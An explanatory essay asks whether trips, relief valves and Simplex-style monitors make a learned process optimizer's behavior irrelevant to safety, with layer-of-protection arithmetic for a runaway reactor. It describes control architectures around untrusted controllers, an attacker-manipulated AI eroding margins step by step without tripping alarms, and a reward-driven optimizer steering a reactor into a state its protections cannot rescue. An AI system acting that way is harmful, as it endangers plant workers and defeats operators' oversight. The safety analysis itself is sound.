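# Whether an Independent Safety System Makes a Learned Optimizer's Behavior Irrelevant to Safety

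## Control, trips and relief valves in a process plant, and what the claim says

A process plant, such as an oil refinery, chemical works or paper mill, turns raw materials into products in bulk by heating, mixing, reacting and separating them. Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have a control layer and protective equipment, which engineers deliberately keep separate. The control layer (the "basic process control system" in the standards) continuously holds temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where the operators want them. The protective equipment acts only when the process becomes dangerous, so it may sit idle for years. Emergency trips shut the process down, and relief valves let pressure out before a vessel bursts.

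Engineers have begun to use machine learning in the control layer. A learned optimizer is a controller, or a program that chooses targets for other controllers, whose behavior comes from training on data or simulation. Engineers cannot check it line by line as they would ordinary control logic, which would normally be a safety concern. Some engineers argue that its behavior is irrelevant to safety because the trips and relief valves are separate from it and act regardless of what it does. This is the irrelevance claim. The claim has several versions, some stronger than others, and distinguishing them requires a concrete example of a plant and some simple arithmetic.

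### One reactor and its layers

In a closed vessel, two liquids react and give off heat (an exothermic reaction), which coolant carries away through a jacket around the vessel. Heat also speeds up the reaction. According to JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, heat removal grows linearly as the temperature rises, while heat production grows exponentially. If the vessel is in balance at 80 °C with coolant at 40 °C, and the reaction doubles its speed with every ten degrees, then at 90 °C it produces twice the heat. The jacket removes only a quarter more, because the temperature gap to the coolant has grown from 40 degrees to 50. The temperature then climbs faster and faster, which is called thermal runaway. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, notes that the temperature itself may not be the major hazard. The pressure that develops with it can break the vessel open.

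A learned optimizer sets two setpoints for this reactor, the temperature and the feed rate that the ordinary controllers maintain. A hotter reactor with a faster feed makes more product per hour, so running close to the limits is profitable. HSE lists the failures that engineers typically consider when working out the worst case for a batch or semi-batch reactor: loss of cooling, loss of stirring, the rate at which reactants are added, and reactant temperature. The optimizer's setpoints directly affect the last two.

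Four layers stand between a bad setpoint and a burst vessel.

The control loops come first. A sensor measures the reactor temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and the coolant valve opens or closes a little. Another loop does the same for the feed. The optimizer sits above these loops. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe this arrangement as setpoint scheduling: the lower loops hold the setpoints, and the learned program moves them to meet economic objectives as costs and demand change. Training searches for a policy, a rule from the state of the plant to an action, that keeps the expected total cost low. Limits can enter the training problem as constraints of the form

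P(xₜ ∈ Xₜ) ≥ 1 − δₜ

where xₜ is the state of the plant at time t, Xₜ is the permitted region, and δₜ is a small tolerated probability of being outside it. A policy can therefore satisfy a temperature limit in this form and still exceed it now and then.

The next layer of protection is an alarm, which sounds in the control room if pressure rises past a threshold that engineers label "high". An operator can then cut the feed or increase the cooling.

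The trip acts at a higher threshold, called "high-high". Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that control can fail because a disturbance is too large or too sudden, or because the control system's own hardware or software has failed. A poor setpoint from an optimizer resembles the second case, except that all the hardware may be working. The trip has its own pressure sensor, logic solver (a dedicated computer or relay circuit) and valves. When the pressure passes the high-high mark, the logic solver moves the valves to stop the feed and open an emergency coolant supply. The sensors, logic solver and valves together make up the safety instrumented system. A single automatic shutdown action of that system is called a trip, or a safety instrumented function in the standards.

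The last safeguard is the relief valve, a mechanical device that opens at a set pressure and vents the vessel. It contains no software and takes no signal from anything else in the plant. Scilly's *The Protection of Exothermic Processes* describes relief devices as the traditional protection for this kind of reaction, but says that fitting one is not feasible on some plants. The reactor here has a relief valve large enough to handle the runaway reaction.

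The outer layers of protection are containment walls, fire crews and evacuation plans. They limit the damage after a release, and the calculations below do not include them.

According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, the current 2010 version of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. This is why the learning stays in the control layer. She attributes the restriction to the difficulty of specifying, verifying and predicting what a trained system does. However, the scope of ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes putting conventional protection around a learned controller.

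### Demands and hidden faults

A demand occurs when the process reaches a state where a protection layer must act. For the trip, that state is pressure at the high-high mark. A layer's demand rate is the number of demands on it per year. In a process plant this rate should be low, because the control layer handles normal operation and the safety system is needed only when control fails or meets something it cannot manage, such as a fire. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, place process plants in "low-demand mode" for this reason. The standards set the dividing line at one demand a year. Above it, engineers normally measure how often the trip fails per hour instead of how likely it is to fail on demand.

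The reactor has 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years, which is close to the lowest rate an engineer may assume for an ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems, an engineer may not assume that dangerous failures of such a control system cause demands at a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 a year. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of the standard. An owner who wants to assume a much lower rate has to build the control system to the safety standard.

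The trip may not work when a demand comes, because its valve has seized or its sensor has drifted and reads low. Such faults are called undetected dangerous failures. They disable the layer but go unnoticed in normal running, when the trip does not have to act. Technicians look for them with proof tests, in which they periodically exercise the trip and repair any faults they find. The chance that a layer does not work when a demand comes is its probability of failure on demand. The reactor's trip develops 0.02 undetected dangerous failures a year and is tested every year. A hidden fault lasts half a year on average before the test reveals it, so the average probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

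The standards sort trips into four safety integrity levels by this probability.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip cuts the accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A trip at exactly 0.01 falls on the border between levels 1 and 2. In a very similar example, a tank with a pressure trip and a relief valve, Lundteigen assigns level 2, the more cautious choice. A higher level also means stricter rules for hardware, software, procedures and tools, partly because the calculated probability leaves out some types of failure.

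### Multiplying the layers

Engineers usually combine these figures using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several chemical companies developed it internally in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published the textbook in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the textbook's principal authors, estimates that engineers have carried out several million of these analyses.

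The analyst picks one accident and lists the initiating events that could start it. For each initiating event, the analyst takes its yearly frequency and multiplies it by the probability of failure on demand of every layer that could stop the sequence. The products for all the initiating events add up to the yearly frequency of the accident:

f = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

Here fᵢ is the frequency of initiating event i, and each p is the probability that one layer fails to stop it. The analyst then compares f with the target frequency, which is the highest yearly accident frequency that the owner or regulator accepts for that harm. If f exceeds the target, the plant needs another layer or a better one. In Lundteigen's worked example, the target is one accident in 10,000 years, but the existing layers leave one in 833 years. Adding a trip with a failure probability of 0.05 reduces the frequency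 to one in 16,667 years.

For the reactor there is a single initiating event, loss of control over temperature and pressure, and the figures are these.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Demands on the trip | 0.1 a year |
| Undetected dangerous failures of the trip | 0.02 a year, with a yearly proof test |
| Trip, probability of failure on demand | 0.01 |
| Relief valve, probability of failure on demand | 0.01 |
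| Target frequency | 0.00001 a year (one accident in 100,000 years) |

The trip faces a demand once in ten years and fails one time in a hundred, so the relief valve has to open about once in 1,000 years. It too fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of a burst vessel is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

which is one accident in 100,000 years. The design meets its target exactly, with nothing to spare.

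These values are ordinary. Lundteigen gives 10⁻⁵ a year as a typical criterion for a single hazardous event offshore, ten times stricter than the 10⁻⁴ that the industry often sets for losing a main safety function such as the escape routes. For the relief valve, the first textbook used 0.001 in its example table, but Bridges and colleagues report that the committee behind a 2015 guideline book later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely right. With the older value, the same reactor would have appeared ten times safer than its target requires.

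The calculation leaves out the alarm and the operator. They may well help, but Bridges and colleagues hold that a plant can count a human response as a layer only after validating and documenting it, and they find that most companies have no test program for it. The calculation is also somewhat pessimistic, because it treats every failure of both the trip and the relief valve as a burst vessel, whereas a sound vessel would not be expected to rupture catastrophically until three or four times its maximum working pressure. A slow overpressure might stop before reaching that level, but a runaway reaction is less likely to because it keeps producing its own heat.

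The calculation is deliberately rough. Bridges and colleagues describe the output as an order-of-magnitude approximation, so a result of 0.000015 a year would not differ meaningfully from the target, but a result of 0.0001 would.

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of whatever caused the demand. If the fault that sends the reactor into runaway also stops the trip from detecting it, the chance of both happening is far higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Bridges and colleagues say that without independence, analysts cannot use the method and need fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes. For a safety instrumented system, independence means having its own sensors, logic and valves. Shared sensors, shared networks or a deliberate attack can undermine that independence. The irrelevance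 claim assumes that this reactor has full independence, so the optimizer cannot reach the trip or the relief valve, alter their settings or slow them down. We accept that assumption here, because the disagreement that matters is about what follows from it.

### Three readings of the claim

People who make the claim seldom say which version they mean. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, runs a distillation column with a learned controller and has left the plant's alarms and interlocks active. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) quotes an ENEOS manager who told an industry conference, "The AI model was never the only safety barrier." The article was produced with support from Yokogawa, which co-developed the controller. An engineer could agree with the manager and hold any of the three views below, or none of them.

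**The strong reading** is that no optimizer behavior can cause harm. This conflicts with the calculation above, which gives the reactor a small but nonzero accident frequency. If the optimizer causes any of the demands, it contributes to that risk. Layer of protection analysis never gives a frequency of zero, because every layer has some probability of failure. The strong reading still matters because "the trips will catch it" is easy to hear as a guarantee.

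**The middle reading** is that the accident frequency stays within the target whatever the optimizer does. This is a serious engineering proposition. On this reading, vessels may occasionally burst, but the optimizer cannot make them burst more often than the owner has agreed to accept. The accident frequency is the product of three factors. The trip and the relief valve supply two of them, which by assumption the optimizer cannot affect. The third is the demand rate of 0.1 a year, which is how often the process gets into trouble, and that depends on how the process is run. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, guidance from a British engineering institution, raises the possibility that an AI system outside the safety function might increase the number of demands. To defend the middle reading, one has to explain why no optimizer could raise the demand rate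 far enough to matter, or show that the design has enough margin to absorb the increase, which the reactor does not. One also has to show that the optimizer cannot cause the same harm by a route that neither the trip nor the relief valve covers.

**The weak reading** is that the optimizer needs no safety assessment of its own while the safety system's stated assumptions hold. IEC 61511 requires the specification of a safety instrumented system to include the assumed sources of demand, the assumed demand rate and the requirement for proof-test intervals. For the reactor, the specification would list 0.1 demands a year and a yearly test. If a new optimizer raised the rate to one demand a year, the middle reading would be false. The weak reading would still be true, but it would not apply to the plant because the assumed demand rate would no longer hold.

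That makes the weak reading the easiest to defend, but also the easiest to make trivial. Someone has to establish that the demand rate is 0.1 per year with the optimizer in charge, which seems hard to do in advance without studying how the optimizer behaves. Defenders of this reading can reply that the plant logs every trip, so nobody needs to look inside the optimizer if the count stays low. But at one demand in ten years, it would take many years of logs to confirm the rate.

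## The case that independent protection is enough

Defenders of the irrelevance claim do not have to predict what the optimizer will do. They can assume that it does the worst thing in its power and then check whether the plant survives. A plant that survives the worst possible controller also survives every better one, including a neural network that nobody understands. For the reactor, this worst-case-controller argument has four premises:

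1. The vessel cannot burst unless the pressure first passes the high-high mark.
2. At that mark the trip acts, whatever made the pressure rise.
3. The trip can then bring the reactor back, and if it fails, the relief valve can vent enough to save the vessel.
4. The controller cannot stop the trip or the relief valve from acting.

If all four are true, no controller can burst the vessel. An engineer can check them from the plant's drawings and chemistry, without looking inside the optimizer.

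The argument is appealing partly because nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for the optimizer itself. Many learned optimizers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give the best results. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee that a plant stays within its limits, either during training or afterwards. Process plants typically need to stay within those limits at every time step, and standard training with built-in constraints does not ensure this either.

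### Protection that assumes bad control

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, sets out the thinking behind these premises in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He writes that people who work on AI safety ask how to make an autonomous actor trustworthy, while process safety engineers assume that "every actor can eventually be wrong" and ask how to keep the process safe when the actor is not trustworthy. On this view, operators, controllers, software, sensors and AI systems all fail sooner or later.

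Koelemij also explains why the cause of a deviation matters so little to the protection. A reactor's behavior depends on its physical and chemical state, so a runaway that begins with an operator's mistake can follow the same path as one that begins with a software defect or an AI system's decision. Because the reactor's trip measures pressure, a single sensor covers all of these causes, including ones its designers didn't anticipate.

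The trip's logic is also short enough to check thoroughly, since it only compares one pressure with one number. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) argue that the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with size, so a program ten times as long is far more than ten times as hard to check. Their example is the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada, where the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. For small systems, engineers can prove mathematically that the code matches the design and the design matches the requirements. On this argument, it doesn't matter for safety that nobody can do the same for a large neural network in the control layer.

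Engineers size the relief valve for a worst credible case, such as full feed with no cooling. The optimizer controls only the temperature setpoint and the feed rate. At worst, it can set a very high temperature and the maximum feed rate the pump can deliver. If the valve can handle full feed into an uncooled vessel, no combination of those settings can create a worse case.

This depends on what the engineers counted as credible. An engineer who considered one failure at a time might have sized the valve for a loss of cooling at the normal feed rate. If the optimizer had already raised the feed rate when the cooling failed, the reaction could produce more vapor than the valve can vent. The worst-case-controller argument therefore holds only if the relief calculation covered the worst actions the controller could take, and an older plant's calculation may not have.

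This argument assumes that the controller cannot interfere with the safety system. Koelemij would make that a design rule by forbidding AI systems to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

### The comparison with human operators

Plants already rely on human operators, whose behavior nobody can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who, after major surgery, may press a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump. Nobody can prove that the patient will press it sensibly, so the engineers have to make the whole system safe whatever the patient does. Sha treats human operators and very complex software as the same kind of engineering problem.

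Ordinary control systems get similar treatment. Kenexis, a functional-safety consultancy, says on its *Functional Safety Podcast* that engineers do not have to design the control layer to IEC 61511. A defender of independent protection can fairly ask why a neural network should have to meet a stricter standard than a tired operator or a badly tuned control loop.

This comparison supports the weak reading. If the safety system's assumptions allow for a certain amount of bad control, it should not matter whether that control comes from a person or a program. But the accident calculation includes a frequency for operator errors and one for control failures, so equal treatment would mean including a frequency for the optimizer too, and someone has to justify that number.

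### From one demand to a yearly rate

If the four premises were literally true, the strong reading would follow, and no optimizer behavior could cause harm. In this example, the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, so even the worst controller bursts the vessel on only one demand in 10,000. This limit on harm per demand holds for any optimizer, as long as the equipment is as reliable as the engineers think and can handle the demand. The middle reading needs a limit on harm per year, so its defenders also have to limit the number of demands per year.

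Defenders of independent protection have a reasonable argument that the optimizer adds little risk. A trip stops production, and everyone in the control room notices. If the operators disconnect the optimizer for good after the first trip it causes, even the worst optimizer adds only one demand on the safety system, and with it a 0.0001 chance of a burst vessel. Spread over a plant life of 20 years, that is 0.000005 a year. The reactor's accident frequency rises from 0.00001 to 0.000015 a year, a difference too small to mean much in such a rough calculation.

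This is probably the best defense of the middle reading, and it requires no knowledge of the optimizer. But the operators have to recognize that the optimizer caused the trip, which may be hard if it only moved the reactor closer to the limit and a cooling fault then pushed the reactor over. They also have to keep the optimizer disconnected. If engineers retrain it and switch it back on after each trip, the count starts again. Even then, the accident rate has an upper bound that depends on how often the protection itself fails.

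Koelemij does not conclude from his premises that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. He would let AI into the control layer only if its authority is "bounded, monitored, validated, and overridable", and he wants plants to reassess it periodically because a valid model may not stay valid. He also warns that an attacker who has manipulated the AI system could use it to reduce margin gradually, by shifting setpoints, delaying maintenance and changing alarm priorities in steps that each look plausible. No trip would occur along the way, so a rule to disconnect the optimizer after its first trip would not help. His requirements are therefore stricter than even those of the weak reading.

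### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientists have turned the worst-case-controller argument into a theorem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* for factories whose staff were afraid to update the control software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the whole process, and the technician who wrote the code had left.

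Their solution, called Simplex, has three parts. A complex controller that nobody fully trusts normally runs the plant. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by. A decision module monitors the plant's state and switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Sha explains that the decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without having to judge whether they are good. He sees the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

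The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, compares switching at the safety limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. The switch has to happen inside a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can still bring the plant back. For systems that are close to linear, engineers can describe this region with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its setpoint and always falls while the simple controller is in charge:

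V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is the plant's deviation from the setpoint, and P is a matrix that engineers choose so that the region is as large as possible without crossing any limit. Because V decreases while the simple controller is running, a plant that is inside the region when the switch happens stays inside and returns to the setpoint.

For the reactor, rough arithmetic is enough. Assume as before that the vessel is in balance at 80 °C with coolant at 40 °C, and that heat production doubles every ten degrees. The trip now sends emergency coolant at 10 °C through the same jacket. Reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting, so this calculation ignores any benefit from stopping the feed. With heat production at 80 °C counted as 1, the two sides at temperature T are:

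heat production = 2^((T − 80)/10)

heat removal = (T − 10)/40

| Temperature | Heat production | Heat removal with emergency coolant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 °C | 1.41 | 1.88 |
| 90 °C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 95 °C | 2.83 | 2.13 |

Emergency cooling can rescue the reactor only below 90 °C. The trip has to act at a lower temperature than that because the sensors and valves take time to respond. If they need 30 seconds and the temperature is climbing by 4 degrees a minute, the reactor gains 2 degrees before the coolant arrives, so the trip must act below 88 °C. If a controller could make the temperature climb twice as fast, the trip would have to act below 86 °C. Engineers must therefore set the threshold for the fastest climb that any controller could cause, which they can work out from the pump, the jacket and the chemistry without knowing how the optimizer was trained.

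### What the Simplex guarantee assumes

The guarantee is strong. Sha and colleagues proved that a group of three computers running Simplex can tolerate an unlimited number of software errors in the complex controller. One computer leads and the other two monitor it. If they can detect that the leader has broken the safety rules, they replace it within twice the longest sampling period in the group. In a simpler demonstration on a single computer, the researchers invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked into a program balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. The researchers report that the bugs could not make the control worse.

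Learned controllers fit this scheme well. Foo's slides list neural networks among the technologies suitable for the untrusted part. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex on a path-following mobile robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the decision module needed at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. They also note that the learned controller can use only the region that engineers have certified for the backup, so it loses some performance if the certification is cautious.

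For someone who wants to apply the guarantee to a chemical plant, these are the main assumptions:

- The decision module can observe the relevant state of the plant, and the backup can control it. Sha and colleagues state this outright. In a reactor the relevant state includes the amount of unreacted material, which a thermometer does not measure.
- Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the surrounding architecture, the backup runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault in the assumed fault model. Sha lists these as the properties to verify.
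- The recovery region is right. Foo's slides note that chemical processes typically have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. A broken pump or a fouled jacket can also change the region after they have found it.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses more checks while the system runs, so the backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. The proof still needs a correct decision module, an accurate model of the plant and a safe sequence of commands to start from.

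A trip is a crude form of Simplex, with the high-high mark as the decision module and the shutdown as the simple backup controller. Unlike the optimizer, the backup does not have to make any product. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. Simplex therefore supports the strong reading only for a plant that meets all its assumptions. The theorem puts no limit on the number of takeovers because it assumes the backup works every time. The reactor's trip sometimes fails, so the number of demands on it matters in a real plant.

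*Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement than a trip for particle accelerators and nuclear facilities. A deterministic safety layer has exclusive authority to enforce limits, and it must approve every action from the learned model before it reaches the plant. A trip lets the optimizer's commands through and reacts only when the process has gone wrong.

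If the safety layer can recognize every dangerous action, the design also supports the strong reading. But the design does not rely on that layer alone. It simulates every proposed action first, limits the model to acting slowly compared with the machine, and moves from advice to supervised and then autonomous operation only as evidence accumulates. If the model's behavior were irrelevant to safety, that evidence would matter only for performance. These precautions fit the weak reading better, and they go further than it requires.

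### What the makers and users of these systems say

Several companies make a shorter version of the argument about systems they already run or sell. Their statements are mostly promotional and are not independent evidence of safety. Yokogawa (2022) announced a test at a plant of the Japanese chemical company JSR, in the business that later became ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the permanent adoption of the tested system. Honeywell (2026) introduced a control-room system on 9 June that it had demonstrated for Borouge International, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi. Imubit sells reinforcement-learning optimizers to refineries and other process plants. Evonik described an optimizer at its Oxeno business in the company magazine on 16 November 2026.

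| System | Authority of the AI | Results the company gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yokogawa at ENEOS Materials, since January 2022 | Moves two valves on a distillation column directly | 35 days of continuous control in the first test; 40% less steam than manual control |
| Honeywell at Borouge, proof of concept, June 2026 | Makes recommendations and automated decisions | Predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarms, on average, in several pilots |
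| Imubit, undated web pages | Writes setpoints to the control system, usually after an advisory period | Fewer alarms and fewer demands on safety systems, without figures |
| Evonik Oxeno in Marl and Antwerp, November 2026 | Recommends operating points, and operators decide | About 6% less steam; more than 8.8% less CO₂ |

None of these figures is a count of trips before and after the AI took over, which would be the most direct evidence for or against the middle reading.

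The Japanese system has the longest record. In 2022 Yokogawa and JSR credited the safety of the test to the plant's existing interlocks, other safety functions and planned responses to an AI malfunction. They also listed "same safety as conventional systems" among the algorithm's benefits. The plant's staff came close to making the irrelevance claim in an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Asked whether they had been concerned about letting AI control the plant, they answered, "We had no worries at all," because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI.

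In practice, they were more careful than that answer suggests. Control Global reports that for six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it reports, the AI controlled the process directly, within rule-based limits. One employee recalled that during the 35-day test, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

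An ENEOS manager says that the system has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. This is encouraging, but four years is too short to show much about rare events. Even if that means the AI has never caused a demand on a trip, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 demands a year (at 95% confidence), compared with the 0.1 assumed in the reactor's design. The record also comes from a distillation column, so it would not apply directly to a reactor that can run away.

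Honeywell does not mention trips or a separate safety system in its announcement. Its safety case is that AI agents deal with abnormal situations before they develop. This puts the AI partly in the operator's place, which matters for any plant where the operator's response to an alarm counts as a protection layer. If the same AI can cause the problem and is supposed to respond to it, that layer is no longer independent. The reactor's calculation does not include the operator's response, so its result would not change.

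Evonik's system is the easiest to defend because a person makes the final decision. It reduces safety margins, but these margins protect product quality. Koelemij would still not exempt it, because advice can change what operators do.

Imubit makes the most explicit statement about separation, saying that its optimizer never alters or bypasses the logic of the safety instrumented system, which retains every final safety decision. On another page, the company says that plants with continuous optimization typically see fewer demands on their safety systems, and it advises customers to track the number. That advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety. An optimizer that can lower the demand rate by keeping the process steady can presumably also raise it by running the process badly.

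## The case that the optimizer remains a safety matter

On average, the reactor's trip and relief valve fail to prevent the vessel from bursting in one demand out of 10,000. Opponents of the irrelevance claim can accept that figure and still argue that the optimizer matters, because the burst rate is that figure multiplied by the demand rate. If the optimizer causes three times as many demands, the vessel bursts about three times as often, even though the protection is as good as before. The increase slows at much higher demand rates, because each demand also reveals any hidden fault in the trip.

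The reactor's design only just meets its target, so it cannot absorb the increase. Another layer would add margin for a worse controller, but someone would have to work out how much margin the optimizer needs, and that depends on how it behaves. The best defense of the middle reading is that the optimizer can be disconnected after the first trip it causes. That may well work, but only because people watch what the optimizer does and respond to it.

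### Four premises and a question about learning

The middle reading needs four premises. Any one of them could fail while the other three hold.

| Premise | What it means for the reactor | Effect of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The layers work often enough | The trip and the relief valve each fail one time in 100 | If the trip fails three times in 100, the vessel bursts three times as often |
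| The demand rate stays as assumed | 0.1 demands a year | At 0.3 demands a year, the vessel bursts about three times as often |
| The layers cover every serious accident sequence | Every runaway raises the pressure in a way that the trip and the valve can handle | If one runaway in 1,000 gets past both, the vessel bursts 11 times as often |
| People keep the layers in working order | Technicians test the trip every year and repair what they find | If they test it every three years, the vessel bursts about three times as often |

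Errors in different premises multiply. Suppose the trip, the relief valve and the demand rate are each three times worse than the engineers believed. No single error of that size would look alarming in such a rough calculation, but together they make accidents 27 times as frequent, with about one burst vessel in 3,700 years instead of one in 100,000.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. If the layers cover 99.9% of runaways, the remaining 0.1% cause ten times as many burst vessels as the covered ones. As protection against covered runaways improves, uncovered runaways account for a larger share of the bursts.

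The optimizer directly affects the demand rate, and its choice of operating conditions also affects which accident sequences are possible. The other two premises concern equipment and people, but they determine how much risk each extra demand adds. If the trip and the valve each actually fail one time in ten, one more demand carries a 0.01 chance of a burst vessel instead of 0.0001.

Operators and ordinary control loops also cause demands, so none of this is specific to machine learning. A fifth question is therefore whether a learned optimizer makes the premises less likely to hold than other controllers do. If it doesn't, the argument still shows that the optimizer belongs in the accident calculation, but gives no reason to treat it more strictly than an ordinary controller.

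### Accidents in which no component fails

Layer of protection analysis treats an accident as a chain of failures that any working layer can break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this leaves out a growing class of accidents. She argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that components can all do what their designers specified and still be dangerous in combination. One of her examples is a computer-controlled batch reactor in England that discharged its contents through the relief valve without any component failing.

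Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Engineers write down the constraints that the plant must obey, such as a maximum pressure, and then ask whether the people, software and equipment that control the plant can enforce them. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the plant's current state, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller can do something dangerous without malfunctioning.

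Leveson also separates reliability from safety. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve meets its specification by studying the valve alone, but has to study the whole plant to judge whether the valve makes it safe. The 0.01 for the reactor's trip is a reliability figure, so it does not measure whether stopping the feed and opening the emergency coolant will be enough in whatever state the optimizer has put the reactor.

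Suppose that a cooler reactor makes fewer by-products, and that training rewarded the optimizer for purity. The optimizer lowers the temperature setpoint from 80 °C to 60 °C but keeps the feed rate the same. The reaction can no longer keep up with the feed, so unreacted material builds up until the vessel holds twice the usual amount. If heat production is proportional to that amount, the earlier formula becomes:

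heat production = 2 × 2^((T − 80)/10)

At 60 °C this gives 0.5, and the ordinary coolant at 40 °C also removes 0.5. The temperature holds steady, and the control room sees a reactor running 20 degrees cooler than usual. But emergency cooling can rescue this reactor only below about 77.5 °C, compared with 90 °C for the normal one. If a disturbance warms the vessel, the trip acts at about 88 °C, as designed. By then the reaction produces heat at a rate of about 3.5 and the emergency coolant removes only 1.95, so the runaway continues.

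The trip has worked but hasn't helped, so only the relief valve is left. The chance of a burst vessel is therefore at least 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and it could be close to 1 if the engineers sized the valve for the usual amount of reactant.

Another trip that stops the feed whenever the reactor is too cold would fix this, so defenders of barriers can reply that it is an ordinary oversight. But the engineers have to think of that trip first, and they may have had no reason to study the case if no operator ever ran the reactor at 60 °C.

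There is little evidence so far on how often conventional analysis misses such cases. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant. One team used HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which experts consider what happens if flow, pressure or another quantity deviates from its intended value. Another team used STPA, a method based on STAMP that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation. The HAZOP team worked before the plant went into operation. An incident occurred later, and the STPA team then studied the same system without knowing about the incident.

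The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement behind the incident, that a gas supply valve should close when a particular reactor trips. The STPA team found the causes with less than half the people and less than half the time. This result comes from one system at one plant, and Leveson, who developed STAMP, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

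Leveson also lists overreliance on protection systems among the organizational causes of accidents. She expects AI in process control to worsen existing problems, such as operators having to supervise automation they don't fully understand, but offers no evidence specific to AI. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) applies STPA to a learned system in warehouses. Most of the accident scenarios he selects involve the system misperceiving its surroundings rather than broken hardware. In one, a gradual change in lighting reduces the robot's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. These scenarios come from an analysis of a proposed design, so they show how a learned controller could go wrong without breaking down, but not how often this happens.

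### Protection that creates new problems

The sociologist Charles Perrow is more pessimistic than Leveson. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. He thinks accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene.

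A runaway reactor is tightly coupled, and its trip could create a new route to an accident. Suppose the trip's pressure sensor starts reading too high, and the trip shuts down a healthy reactor. Emergency coolant fills the jacket, and the vessel goes cold with reactant still inside. Because of the trip, someone now has to restart the reactor from an unusual state, perhaps with an optimizer that trained mostly on steady operation.

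Perrow's objection seems fairly weak for this reactor, though. The trip and the relief valve are too simple to add much complexity, and the objection also applies to a plant with any kind of controller. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticizes Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also use less hazardous materials or loosen the links between parts, which often makes a plant simpler.

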